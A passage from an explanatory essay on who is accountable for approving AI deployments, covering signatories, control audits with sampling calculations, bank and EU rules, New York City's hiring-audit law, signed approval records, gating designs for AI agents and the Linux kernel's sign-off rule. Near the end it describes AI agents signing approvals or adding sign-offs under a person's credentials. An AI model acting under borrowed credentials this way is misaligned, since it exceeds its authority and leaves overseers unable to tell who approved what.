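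The EU's medicines rules go furthest in restricting the technology itself. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex on AI, Annex 22, to its manufacturing guide, and took comments until October. In critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that do not change in use and always give the same output for the same input. It would bar generative AI from these tasks. In other tasks, qualified staff would have to make sure that a generative model's output was fit for purpose.

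The draft would also make an expert in the manufacturing process responsible for the description of what the model is for, and the company would have to approve that description before acceptance testing starts. The model would have to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company would have to measure how well its existing staff perform. The people who train the model would not be allowed access to the test data. If the company tested a model less thoroughly because a person would make the final decision, it would have to keep records of that person's reviews.

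The legal profession has added fewer rules specific to AI. Rule 11 already covers false citations, whether or not AI produced them. Under the American Bar Association's main ethics opinion on generative AI, from July 2024, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, or draw on somebody who does. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task.

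Doctors have been more concerned about having to sign for things they had no means of checking. American Medical Association policy, reproduced in a resolution by Tyroch (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, holds that developers of autonomous diagnostic or treatment systems must accept liability for those systems' failures, and that physicians should not be liable for a product's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its safety. But the Council of Autism Service Providers' *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis* warns that some US states have upheld licensing agreements that make the healthcare provider solely responsible for interpreting the AI's output correctly. Under such agreements, sign-off by a qualified professional protects the vendor at least as much as the patient.

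### Who is qualified to approve an AI deployment?

No general licence to approve AI systems exists. The EU AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems but does not create a profession for that work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to be held to the standards of an engineering licence. The same standard of care would apply to upgrades as to the first launch, so it would cover a vendor's July update as well as the April approval. Engineers, whom NSPE represents, would gain work from the proposal, and it would not apply to a home insurer unless regulators treated a delayed claim as a public safety matter. For now, an organisation has to choose a signatory with some other kind of credential.

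A domain licence is the most demanding of these. The medical association defines a "qualified human" as a licensed physician able to provide the same service independently, without AI. Someone who meets that definition can tell when an output is wrong, at least one case at a time. The licence is also public, and its holder can lose it. But it does not show whether the holder can judge a test of 2,000 cases, or notice that the vendor tuned the model on some of them. At the insurer, the nearest equivalent is probably an experienced claims adjuster, who in many countries needs no licence.

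Short AI certificates cover the missing subject only superficially. AI CERTs' *AI+ Doctor Practitioner* (2025) is a fairly typical commercial example. According to its prospectus, applicants need basic medical knowledge, some data literacy and enthusiasm for technology. Its eight modules include finding uses for AI in a hospital department, reading measures such as sensitivity (the share of real cases a test catches) and questioning vendors' claims. Someone who completes it should at least know which questions to ask. But the certificate can't show that they would recognise a bad answer in a real report, and they could keep working if the company withdrew it.

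Some organisations will do better to look at what the person has done. In the same NCEES newsletter, the council's president, Elizabeth Beckett, imagines designing engineering licences from scratch. She would keep examinations but give more weight to portfolios of work, verified project experience, peer assessment and evidence of decisions made in real conditions. She also suggests new models for fields outside traditional licensing that pose a risk to the public.

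The insurer could apply this to its validator fairly easily. It could take an old test report, alter it to show that 300 of the 2,000 test claims had also been used to tune the model and that the pass marks were dated after the results, and ask the candidate whether to approve. Someone who finds both faults has shown the relevant skill more directly than a certificate could. However, the employer sets and marks the exam and also wants the system launched, so an outsider should do the marking. A candidate who fails can also get the same job elsewhere, because nobody keeps a register.

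The best available signatory for most AI deployments is therefore someone who has a licence in the relevant field, where one exists, and has also passed a practical test of this kind, though few people will have both.

### Splitting the attestation

That shortage is the most serious objection to professional sign-off. The claims adjuster knows which claims look fraudulent but can't assess the sampling, and the statistician who can assess it has never handled a claim. If either signs for the whole system, they are partly guessing, and licensing is supposed to prevent people from signing outside their competence.

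Supporters reply that no one should sign for the whole. Instead, several people can sign a split attestation, each covering only what they examined. The engineering rules already allow two or more engineers to seal the same document if a note under each seal states the subject that engineer answers for. They also allow one engineer to coordinate an entire project if the engineer responsible for each technical part seals that part. North Carolina's rule, as published by Justia, requires people licensed and competent in the other disciplines to do those portions. Qualified Persons similarly sign confirmations for each factory.

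Splitting also resolves an apparent inconsistency in NSPE's recommendation of third-party verification of AI with a professional engineer in responsible charge. A third party necessarily arrives after the design is finished, but the engineer could be in responsible charge of the verification, and sign for that, without claiming anything about how the developer built the model.

At the insurer, the analyst would still sign for the purpose of the system. The approval could then rest on four further statements.

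| Signatory | What they examined | What they sign for | What they do not sign for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior claims adjuster | 200 of the test claims, from the full files, without seeing which queue the system or the original handler chose | The system chose the right queue for 192 of the 200 | Whether the 200 are typical |
| Validator | How the test claims were picked, the test code, all the results and the model's fingerprint | The figures are reproducible for this version, and the sample matches last year's mix of claims | Whether the adjuster judged each claim correctly |
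| Release engineer | The fingerprint and settings of the live system | The live system is the one that was tested | Whether it is any good |
| Head of claims | The other statements and the gaps between them | Together they cover the intended use, and she accepts the remaining risk and can halt the system | Technical errors that she could not reasonably have noticed |

An investigator can test each of these statements separately. In September, the regulator could give the same 200 files to another adjuster, ask a second statistician to rerun the test, and compare the two fingerprints. It would also know whom to question about any difference. A single signature reading "validated and approved" would not show the regulator what to check or whom to question.

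Even if every statement in the table is true, the customer could still have waited eleven weeks. Suppose the insurer receives 400 claims a week. Handlers used to send 5% of them, or 20 claims, to the fraud team, which could clear 20 a week. The system detects suspicious details that handlers missed and sends 11%, or 44 claims. The adjuster agrees that those claims deserve a closer look, but the team's backlog grows by 24 a week. When the customer's claim joins the queue in late June, nine weeks after the launch, 216 claims are ahead of it, which is almost eleven weeks' work.

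None of the specialists made a mistake. The 11% was in the validator's report and the fraud team's capacity was in a staffing plan, but nobody had asked a specialist to compare them. That job belongs to whoever signs for the whole deployment, like the engineer who coordinates a project. It takes less statistical knowledge than the validator's work and more knowledge of how the department runs, so the head of claims is a reasonable choice. Her statement should say that she compared the system's expected output with the capacity of every team that receives it. If it says only that she read the other statements, the insurer will have the committee problem again, even though the people signing are better qualified.

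Splitting the attestation also takes more work, because four people have to review each new version. With weekly updates, the insurer would need to decide which changes require all four signatures and which need only an automatic test and the release engineer's signature. A factory faces a similar choice when it changes a process, and its Qualified Person depends on a quality system to ensure that nobody skips the checks. The insurer's practitioners would also depend on such a system, and their signatures would not show that it had worked throughout the year.

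## The case for auditing the organisation's controls

Even a qualified signatory can sign without reading, so auditors of controls put little weight on any one signature and examine the process that produced a year's worth of them. At a well-run insurer, an analyst proposes an AI use, a validator, who gains nothing from the launch, tests it, and a manager approves or refuses it. Anyone who wanted to launch an untested system would need the other two to cooperate, or would have to forge records in other departments' files. They might get away with this once, but doing it repeatedly is much harder when an outside auditor chooses which files to examine.

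If one approval in ten rests on a false entry that an auditor would notice, an auditor who checks 59 approvals at random has about a 1 in 500 chance of finding none of the false ones.

The argument depends on the three people being free to disagree. If the analyst, the validator and the head of claims all report to an executive who has promised the board a launch in April, they can all give way to the same pressure without forging anything. Before reading any of the files, an auditor therefore needs to know who sets each person's targets and pay.

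### Independent validation in banks

American banks have applied this idea to their models since before most firms used AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for independent validation, meaning that the people who tested a model should generally not build it, use it or have a stake in whether it passed. Internal auditors then checked that both the builders and the testers had followed the bank's policy.

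On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. An auditor can check that standing by looking for launches that a validator delayed or stopped. If there are none, the auditor has to read the validators' reports to learn whether they had nothing to object to or were ignored.

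In other respects the new guidance is looser. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. They also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance.

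Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in a May speech, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects that nothing replaced them. Under the old rules, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. The writer doubts that many banks could now name the person accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes.

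The same piece warns about controls that exist only on paper, and lists WorldCom's internal audit as one. WorldCom is a poor example, because its internal auditors uncovered the company's accounting fraud in 2002 after its finance chief had tried to delay their work. They succeeded because they could get into the ledgers themselves instead of relying on what managers showed them.

The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. A consulting firm's summary, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, according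 to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns the FDIC's examinations of banks' IT.

Examiners have asked banks about agents anyway. In October, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, reported that the three agencies wanted to know whether banks could track and audit their agents' decisions. On 4 November, the OCC released *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners named after the US administration's new term for AI. One of its six "pillars" is assurance, meaning evidence that controls keep working.

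The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document. Some of the ideas would still be useful to any auditor. A bank could state the limits of an AI use in testable terms and treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. At the insurer, that would catch staff who used the claims queues to set premiums, even if the premiums were fair.

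According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC also warns that a reviewer who only clicks a button may not be providing meaningful oversight, and that ordinary validation may fall short when a system gives different answers to similar prompts or its vendor changes it often. The OCC's own framework has a similar problem. In a footnote, the OCC (2026) discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but it does not name that person.

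### The EU AI Act

The EU has written some of these controls into law for AI uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not on the list, so the example here is again an employer that buys a tool to screen job applicants.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally bars acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is the closest the Act comes to the separation of duties that auditors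 like.

Article 17 requires the provider to run a documented quality management system, with procedures for testing before, during and after development. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. An auditor could compare that framework with the names on the provider's test reports.

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The employer must also keep the system-generated logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If it keeps them for only six months, an applicant who learns eight months after the decision that software rejected her may find that the logs have been deleted.

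Article 26 does not require a private employer to record who decided to use the tool, or on what evidence. The accountability framework in Article 17 covers the vendor's staff. An employer could therefore have trained overseers and complete logs but be unable to name the person who approved the purchase.

The provider of a hiring tool also does its own conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Only some systems, mainly biometric ones, may need an outside body to do this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders seldom regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them differently and rarely publish the results.

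None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

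Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before the deadline comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer that starts using an established screening tool in November 2027 may therefore have none of these duties until a vendor's update counts as a substantial modification. It will need good version records to know when that happens.

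### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor or deployer can show a customer a certificate that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and reviews by which an organisation governs its AI. The standard requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, and have top management review the results.

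An outside certification body first reads the organisation's documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. It returns every year and repeats the full audit in the third year. The audit is better evidence than a policy document because an outsider has looked for records showing that the process took place.

But the certificate applies to the management system, and the auditor does not test whether any particular AI model is accurate or fair. The organisation also chooses the scope. An insurer could obtain a certificate for its customer-service chatbot team and display it on a website that sells home insurance, though the audit did not cover the claims department. An organisation may also leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies this in a document called the statement of applicability. A customer who wants to rely on the certificate should ask for the scope and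 that document.

The certificate also does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

### Auditing a year of approvals

Suppose the insurer's board hires an outside auditor to check every deployment decision of the past year. The insurer's register lists 300 approvals, covering new uses, extensions and new versions of existing systems.

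The auditor first defines the population, the full set of decisions the audit should cover. The register alone is not enough, because a system that nobody approved will not be in it, so she compares it with the payments ledger, the log of software releases, and the list of vendors with access to customer data. She finds that 312 uses and versions went live, and that twelve of them, including the July update to the claims system, had no approval. Those twelve may be the most important finding of the audit, and she could not have found them by sampling from the register.

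Next, before seeing any files, she decides what counts as a defect. A record fails if the test report is missing or is dated after the approval, if the live version's fingerprint doesn't match the approved version's, if the approver's authority had lapsed, or if the validator reported to the person who proposed the use. She then draws the sample from the 300 approvals herself, using a random number generator. She doesn't tell the insurer which files she wants until she is ready to read them, because staff with a fortnight's notice would have time to tidy them.

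For each approval, the auditor checks every entry against something the approver did not control, such as the vendor's delivery log, the board's minutes or the document system's record of when the test report arrived. Logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace make this much easier. Finally, she interviews the signatory, asking the sort of questions an engineering board would ask. She also asks about the last proposal the signatory turned down, then confirms that the refusal happened.

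How many approvals she needs depends on what she wants to be able to say. Suppose that 5% of all the records are defective. The chance that one record drawn at random is sound is 0.95, and the chance that all n records in the sample are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.95^n. She wants a clean sample to be unlikely, with a probability of 5% at most, if the records are really that bad:

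0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

She therefore needs 59 records. If she finds no defects in them, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the approvals are defective.

One failure changes the sum, because she must now add the probability of finding exactly one defect among the n:

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 93. The same method gives the other entries in this table, all at 95% confidence.

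| Defects found in the sample | Records needed to show fewer than 10% defective | Fewer than 5% | Fewer than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

An auditor should decide in advance how many records to test. If she starts with 59 and adds another 34 only if one record fails, a process with a 5% defect rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Auditors are strongly tempted to extend a sample until the result improves, especially when the client is paying.

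The formula assumes a very large population, so a sample of 59 is slightly larger than she needs from 300. A firm that made only 20 deployment decisions in the year gains almost nothing from sampling, and the auditor should read all 20.

Auditors should also examine the most important records more closely. A faulty approval of the claims queue can hurt thousands of customers, while one for a tool that tidies meeting notes may hurt nobody. OCC examiners have a good rule for this, which is to rank systems by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. At the insurer, the auditor would read every approval of a system that affects customers' money and sample the rest.

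The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every defect she sees. If she notices only half of them, a process with 5% defects looks to her like one with 2.5%, and she needs 119 clean records to reach the same conclusion.

### Why a clean sample says little about judgement

Suppose the sample includes the approval of 14 April, which overloaded the fraud team. The record still passes on every point. The validator's report arrived before the approval, the fingerprints match, the board's delegation was in force, and the validator worked in a different department from the analyst.

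The auditor tested whether the insurer had followed its controls, and none of them required anyone to compare the system's expected output with the team's capacity. An audit of controls is limited by the controls the organisation chose to write.

Records are easier to check than reasons. Two auditors will agree on whether a report is older than an approval, but they may well disagree on whether a careful manager would have approved the system, and the insurer can dispute their judgement. Auditors therefore tend to test what they can settle, and organisations learn to produce the records that auditors look for. An insurer that knows the auditor will look for a completed risk form, for example, will complete one. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable".

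An auditor can go further by redoing the work, which auditors call reperformance. She could hire a second statistician to repeat the validator's tests on fresh claims, or plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, to measure how often the reviewers catch them. These methods test judgement, but each repeat might take weeks, so she might have time for only about six. If all six found the validation sound, she could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 39% of the insurer's validations were unsound.

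Supporters can answer that paperwork failures still matter and are common enough to be worth finding. If an insurer cannot produce a test report for its claims system, its regulator learns something important, whatever the head of claims was thinking. The FCA's October findings that some firms had no formal process for approving AI uses suggest that judgement is not yet the main worry at many organisations.

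### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has the best-documented experience with compulsory AI audits. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

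The city's rules apply only where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. The employer is the first to judge whether it meets any of these conditions, so one that believes its recruiters really make the decisions can conclude that it needs no audit.

Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Nobody outside could tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The insurer's auditor faced the same difficulty with the twelve unapproved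 systems, but could consult a payments ledger, which a member of the public cannot do.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law, and concluded that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The definition had become so narrow that most companies considered their products exempt, and auditors had great trouble getting data from employers and vendors. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem was, but their findings are consistent with the counts from the websites.

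The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective".

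A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, so chance differences in sampling cannot explain the gap.

If the state's auditors were right about all 17, the department was catching about one problem in 17. A reviewer who caught defects at that rate would need more than 1,000 clean files, instead of 59, to show that fewer than 5% were defective. The sampling calculation is the easy part of an audit, and it can be meaningless if the reviewer is poor at finding defects.

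The department also waited for complaints, and in two years it received two. The state's auditors made 12 test calls to see how staff handled people who tried to complain, and staff routed only 3 correctly. According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Those were the employers it most needed to find. DCI Consulting reports that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

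Governments have not audited their own AI much better. In an April 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller found that none of the agencies examined had regularly checked its AI for accuracy, bias or reliability (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*). In August 2026, City & State New York (2026) reported that New York City had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on AI governance. A spokesperson pointed out that the city's latest annual inventory had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The city still relied on its agencies to report which tools they used, so an auditor who samples from that inventory will miss any tool an agency left out.

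## The case for digitally signed records

An auditor who draws 59 approvals at random still relies on nobody having altered the files before she chose them, and an administrator with enough access could also edit some of the records she checks them against. To prevent this, advocates of digitally signed records think each approval should be signed so that an outsider can check it without trusting the organisation, and that an AI system without a signed approval should be unable to go live.

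Their argument depends on when people write records. Somebody who fills in an approval form in September, after the regulator's letter has arrived, knows which facts turned out to matter, and an ordinary database will let them date it 14 April. Some practitioners in the survey that Brandes cites described colleagues adjusting records in this way. If the release system blocks every launch that lacks a signed approval, the approval has to exist by launch day. Saparning (2026) writes that "authorisation without evidence is opinion" in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, one of two proposals from this year for putting the idea into practice.

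Supporters also point to speed. The fine for TSB's former technology chief came five years after the bank's failure, and the insurer's auditor found twelve unapproved systems only at the end of the year. A release system could have stopped most of those twelve on the day someone tried to install them.

### Signing the April approval

The release engineer first computes hashes of the files containing the model, the insurer's instructions and settings, and the validator's report. A hash, called the "fingerprint" in the insurer's record, is a short code that a standard function computes from a file of any size. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code has 64 characters. Changing one pass mark in the test report from 90% to 89% produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

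This works only for files the insurer holds. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the insurer can hash its settings but not the model. It then needs the vendor to sign a statement of which version is running, and has to trust that the statement is true.

The head of claims approves a short statement that contains the hashes, her name and role, the purpose (sorting new home claims under €20,000 into three queues) and an expiry date of 14 October. Because all of this is in one text, nobody can transfer her approval from this version to another.

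She has a private key, which she keeps, and a public key, which she shares with anyone who might want to check her signature. Her software combines the private key with a hash of the statement to make the signature. A checker puts the public key, the statement and the signature into a standard test, which returns valid or invalid. If someone changes the expiry date to December, the test returns invalid. The public key can't be used to make a signature, so the insurer can publish it.

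The signed statement then goes into an append-only log, a record that lets people add entries but exposes any attempt to change or remove one. A simple version chains the entries together:

code(n) = hash(code(n−1) + entry n)

Suppose the log has 300 entries and an administrator wants to rewrite entry 40. Every code from 40 to 300 would change, but a computer could recalculate all 261 in less than a second. If the insurer holds the only copy, the chain wouldn't reveal the change. If the insurer sends the latest code to its outside auditor every evening, the administrator's new chain won't match the auditor's copies. Those copies also show that an approval included in the 14 April code existed by that date.

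On 21 April the release system recomputes the hashes from the files it is about to install and looks for matching statements from the validator and the head of claims. It stops the installation if a signature is missing, has expired, covers another version, or was made with the key of someone without authority to approve. Purpose is harder for software to check. The release system can confirm that the model will receive only home claims, but not whether staff will use the queues to set premiums.

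A check at installation also misses any change that the vendor makes on its own servers. To catch an update like the one in July, the claims software would have to check the version every morning and stop sending claims if it had changed. Then 400 claims a week would go back to the handlers, and without a plan for that, managers would demand a way round the check within days. The insurer needs an exception anyway, because an urgent security fix can't wait for a signatory to return from holiday. It could accept one signature in an emergency, let it expire after 48 hours, and have the auditor review every case, but switching the system off should never need a signature.

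The 14 April approval would have passed all these checks, as it passed the auditor's, and the fraud queue would still have been overloaded.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a design that could have caught the overload. It borrows from how institutions control powerful people. A doctor in the United States can prescribe a controlled drug only with a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid federal registration, each from a separate source, though nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. Salfeld-Nebgen wants AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, to meet similar conditions before any action that is hard to undo.

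In the main example, an agent has written some software and wants to release it. The agent has no power to do so. It asks a central program, the hub, which issues a random identifier for that one request and a list of the evidence required. The agent then goes to three services: one ran the software's tests, one holds the code reviews and one scans for security flaws. Each signs its answer, together with the identifier and an expiry time, using a key that the agent doesn't have. The agent can therefore deliver the evidence but not forge it. When it returns, the hub does five things:

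- It verifies each signature against a public key registered in advance.
- It rejects any answer with a different identifier, so the agent can't reuse evidence from an earlier release.
- It rejects any answer that has expired.
- It rejects the request if an answer is missing.
- It collects the facts from the answers that passed, and labels them by source where two services use the same name for something.

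The hub then applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved, all review comments must be resolved, and the scan must have found no serious flaw. If any condition fails, the hub refuses. The rule always gives the same result for the same facts, so an outsider can rerun the decision from the log.

At the insurer, the validator's system could sign that the model will send 44 claims a week to the fraud team, and the staffing system could sign that the team can clear 20. A rule that referrals must not exceed the team's capacity would have blocked the launch. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the organisation to write such rules and decide which actions need them, and nobody at the insurer had thought of this one. But once the rule exists, a busy manager can't forget to apply it.

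The design is weaker on human accountability because the review service signs a count, "approvals >= 2", and the reviewers sign nothing. The log can prove that the service reported at least two approvals, but an investigator would have to get the reviewers' names from the service's records, which somebody may have edited. An organisation could fix this by requiring each reviewer to sign their approval.

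Salfeld-Nebgen has published working code as a proof of concept, but the paper reports no trial in an organisation and no measurements of delay or error. Salfeld-Nebgen warns that collecting several signatures for each action may be too burdensome for routine work, and that the system depends on the services being honest and keeping their keys safe, because the hub verifies only that a service signed a fact, not that the fact is true.

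Saparning's proposal is closer to an operating licence. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) would rate a particular use of a system in a particular country and sector. It consists of five scores, each from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (whether the system behaves as people intend), externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. By default, a high-risk use must reach the threshold on every score. If each threshold is 70, a system that scores 85, 80, 75, 60 and 90 fails because of the 60, even though its average is 78. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold, so a score of 75 give or take 8 would fail.

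Before any scoring, software would check that the "evidence bundle" is complete. The bundle holds documents such as test findings, data histories, monitoring plans and legal declarations, each with its own hash. The result goes into an "audit package" with the policy version, the description of the deployment, the scores, the decision and a hash of each part. An approved system gets a signed certificate that includes the hash of the audit package, the permitted scope, any conditions and an expiry date. The issuer could revoke it after a serious incident or a change to the model. Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

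All of this is a specification. Saparning does not report building a system or scoring a deployment, and gives no formula for turning documents into, say, an alignment score. Saparning also defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but the central rule approves a system when its score is at or above the threshold. Read literally, this would let more dangerous systems pass more easily. Presumably 100 is meant to stand for low risk, but a rule for machines to execute has to state that explicitly.

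Saparning also overstates what hashes can do by claiming that a mismatch would expose a fake audit. A mismatch shows only that somebody altered the report after it was hashed. If a consultant invents the results and then hashes the report, the hashes will match.

The certificate's listed contents do not include a human approver. An investigator could learn from it that a system had permission to run, on what evidence and until when, but not whom to question. The insurer's own nine-field record, even unsigned, would be more useful for identifying that person.

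### Signing in software development

Software developers already use parts of this approach. GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024) announced a service that signs statements about how a program was built and what components it contains. GitHub spares developers the work of managing keys by "placing trust in the security of your GitHub account", so the statements are only as reliable as the account's security. The service can also sign them without anyone having judged whether the program is fit for use.

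The Linux Foundation's *Action Gate* is closer to an approval. It can block changes to the automated scripts that build and release software until an authorised person or organisation has vouched for them. A company that wants accountability should let only a person vouch for changes, because accepting an organisation's name would leave it with the same problem the insurer had in September, an approval with no person accountable for it.

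The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, has the best-known rule about who may sign for work done by AI. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to a proposed change (a patch), certifying that they wrote it or have the right to pass it on as open source. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* currently bars AI agents from adding the line because only humans can legally certify this. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own line and take full responsibility.

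Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed the text after a meeting of senior developers in 2025. His patch, *[PATCH v2] docs*, also points AI tools to the rule from the project's README file, so enforcement depends partly on the tools following instructions.

The original rule also asked contributors to label AI-assisted patches "Assisted-by". In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed removing the model's name from the label, arguing that it gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. On 8 October, the senior developers agreed to drop the label altogether. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some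 contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash if they complied. The current text no longer mentions the label but keeps the human sign-off.

The label depended on people volunteering something that nobody could check and that might embarrass them. An insurer that asks staff to tick a box if they used AI can expect the same result. The sign-off line has lasted because every patch needs one and because maintainers know many of the people who sign. OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin* explains that Git, the program developers use to record changes, adds the line automatically if they type "-s". But the line is plain text, and anyone can set Git to use any name. It also does not guarantee careful review. An article reposted by SoylentNews describes a patch written entirely by AI that slowed the kernel down although people had reviewed and tested it.

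### What a valid signature proves

A digital signature would close only part of the gap that the kernel's plain text leaves. The table covers the questions a regulator might ask about the approval of 14 April.

| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? | What else the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Which key signed? | Yes | Nothing |
| Has anyone changed the statement since? | Yes | Nothing |
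| Which model and test report did it cover? | Yes, through their hashes | The files, to recompute the hashes |
| When did the key sign? | Not alone, because the signer's computer supplies the date | The log, and the daily codes that the auditor holds |
| Did the head of claims press the button? | No | Proof of who held the key and what it takes to use it |
| Did she read the report? | No | Evidence from outside the approval, such as her answers in an interview |
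| Was she competent to judge it? | No | Her qualifications and past decisions |
| Were the test results true? | No | A second tester |

A validator who invents figures and signs them creates a permanent record of invented figures. This still helps the regulator somewhat, because the validator can't later replace the report with a better one. But the validator can claim that somebody else used the key, and the insurer needs to be able to answer that claim.

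### Tying a key to one person

Many organisations couldn't tell from a digital signature who approved an AI deployment. A department may keep one signing key on a server that four managers can reach, so a valid signature doesn't show which of them signed. Or the head of claims may give her assistant her password before going on leave, which lets the assistant sign in her name.

AI agents make this more common. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that machine identities, including agents, service accounts and access tokens, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Agents act with whatever credentials someone has given them. They also pass instructions and credentials to other agents, and organisations rarely verify those handovers or assign anyone to answer for them. Suppose the head of claims lets an AI assistant clear the routine items in her approvals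 queue. If it works under her login and the login unlocks her key, the log will show her signature at 16:52 on 14 April whether or not she was at her desk. The kernel has the same problem. An agent that runs Git with "-s" on a developer's computer breaks the rule by adding a sign-off in the developer's name, which looks the same as one the developer added.

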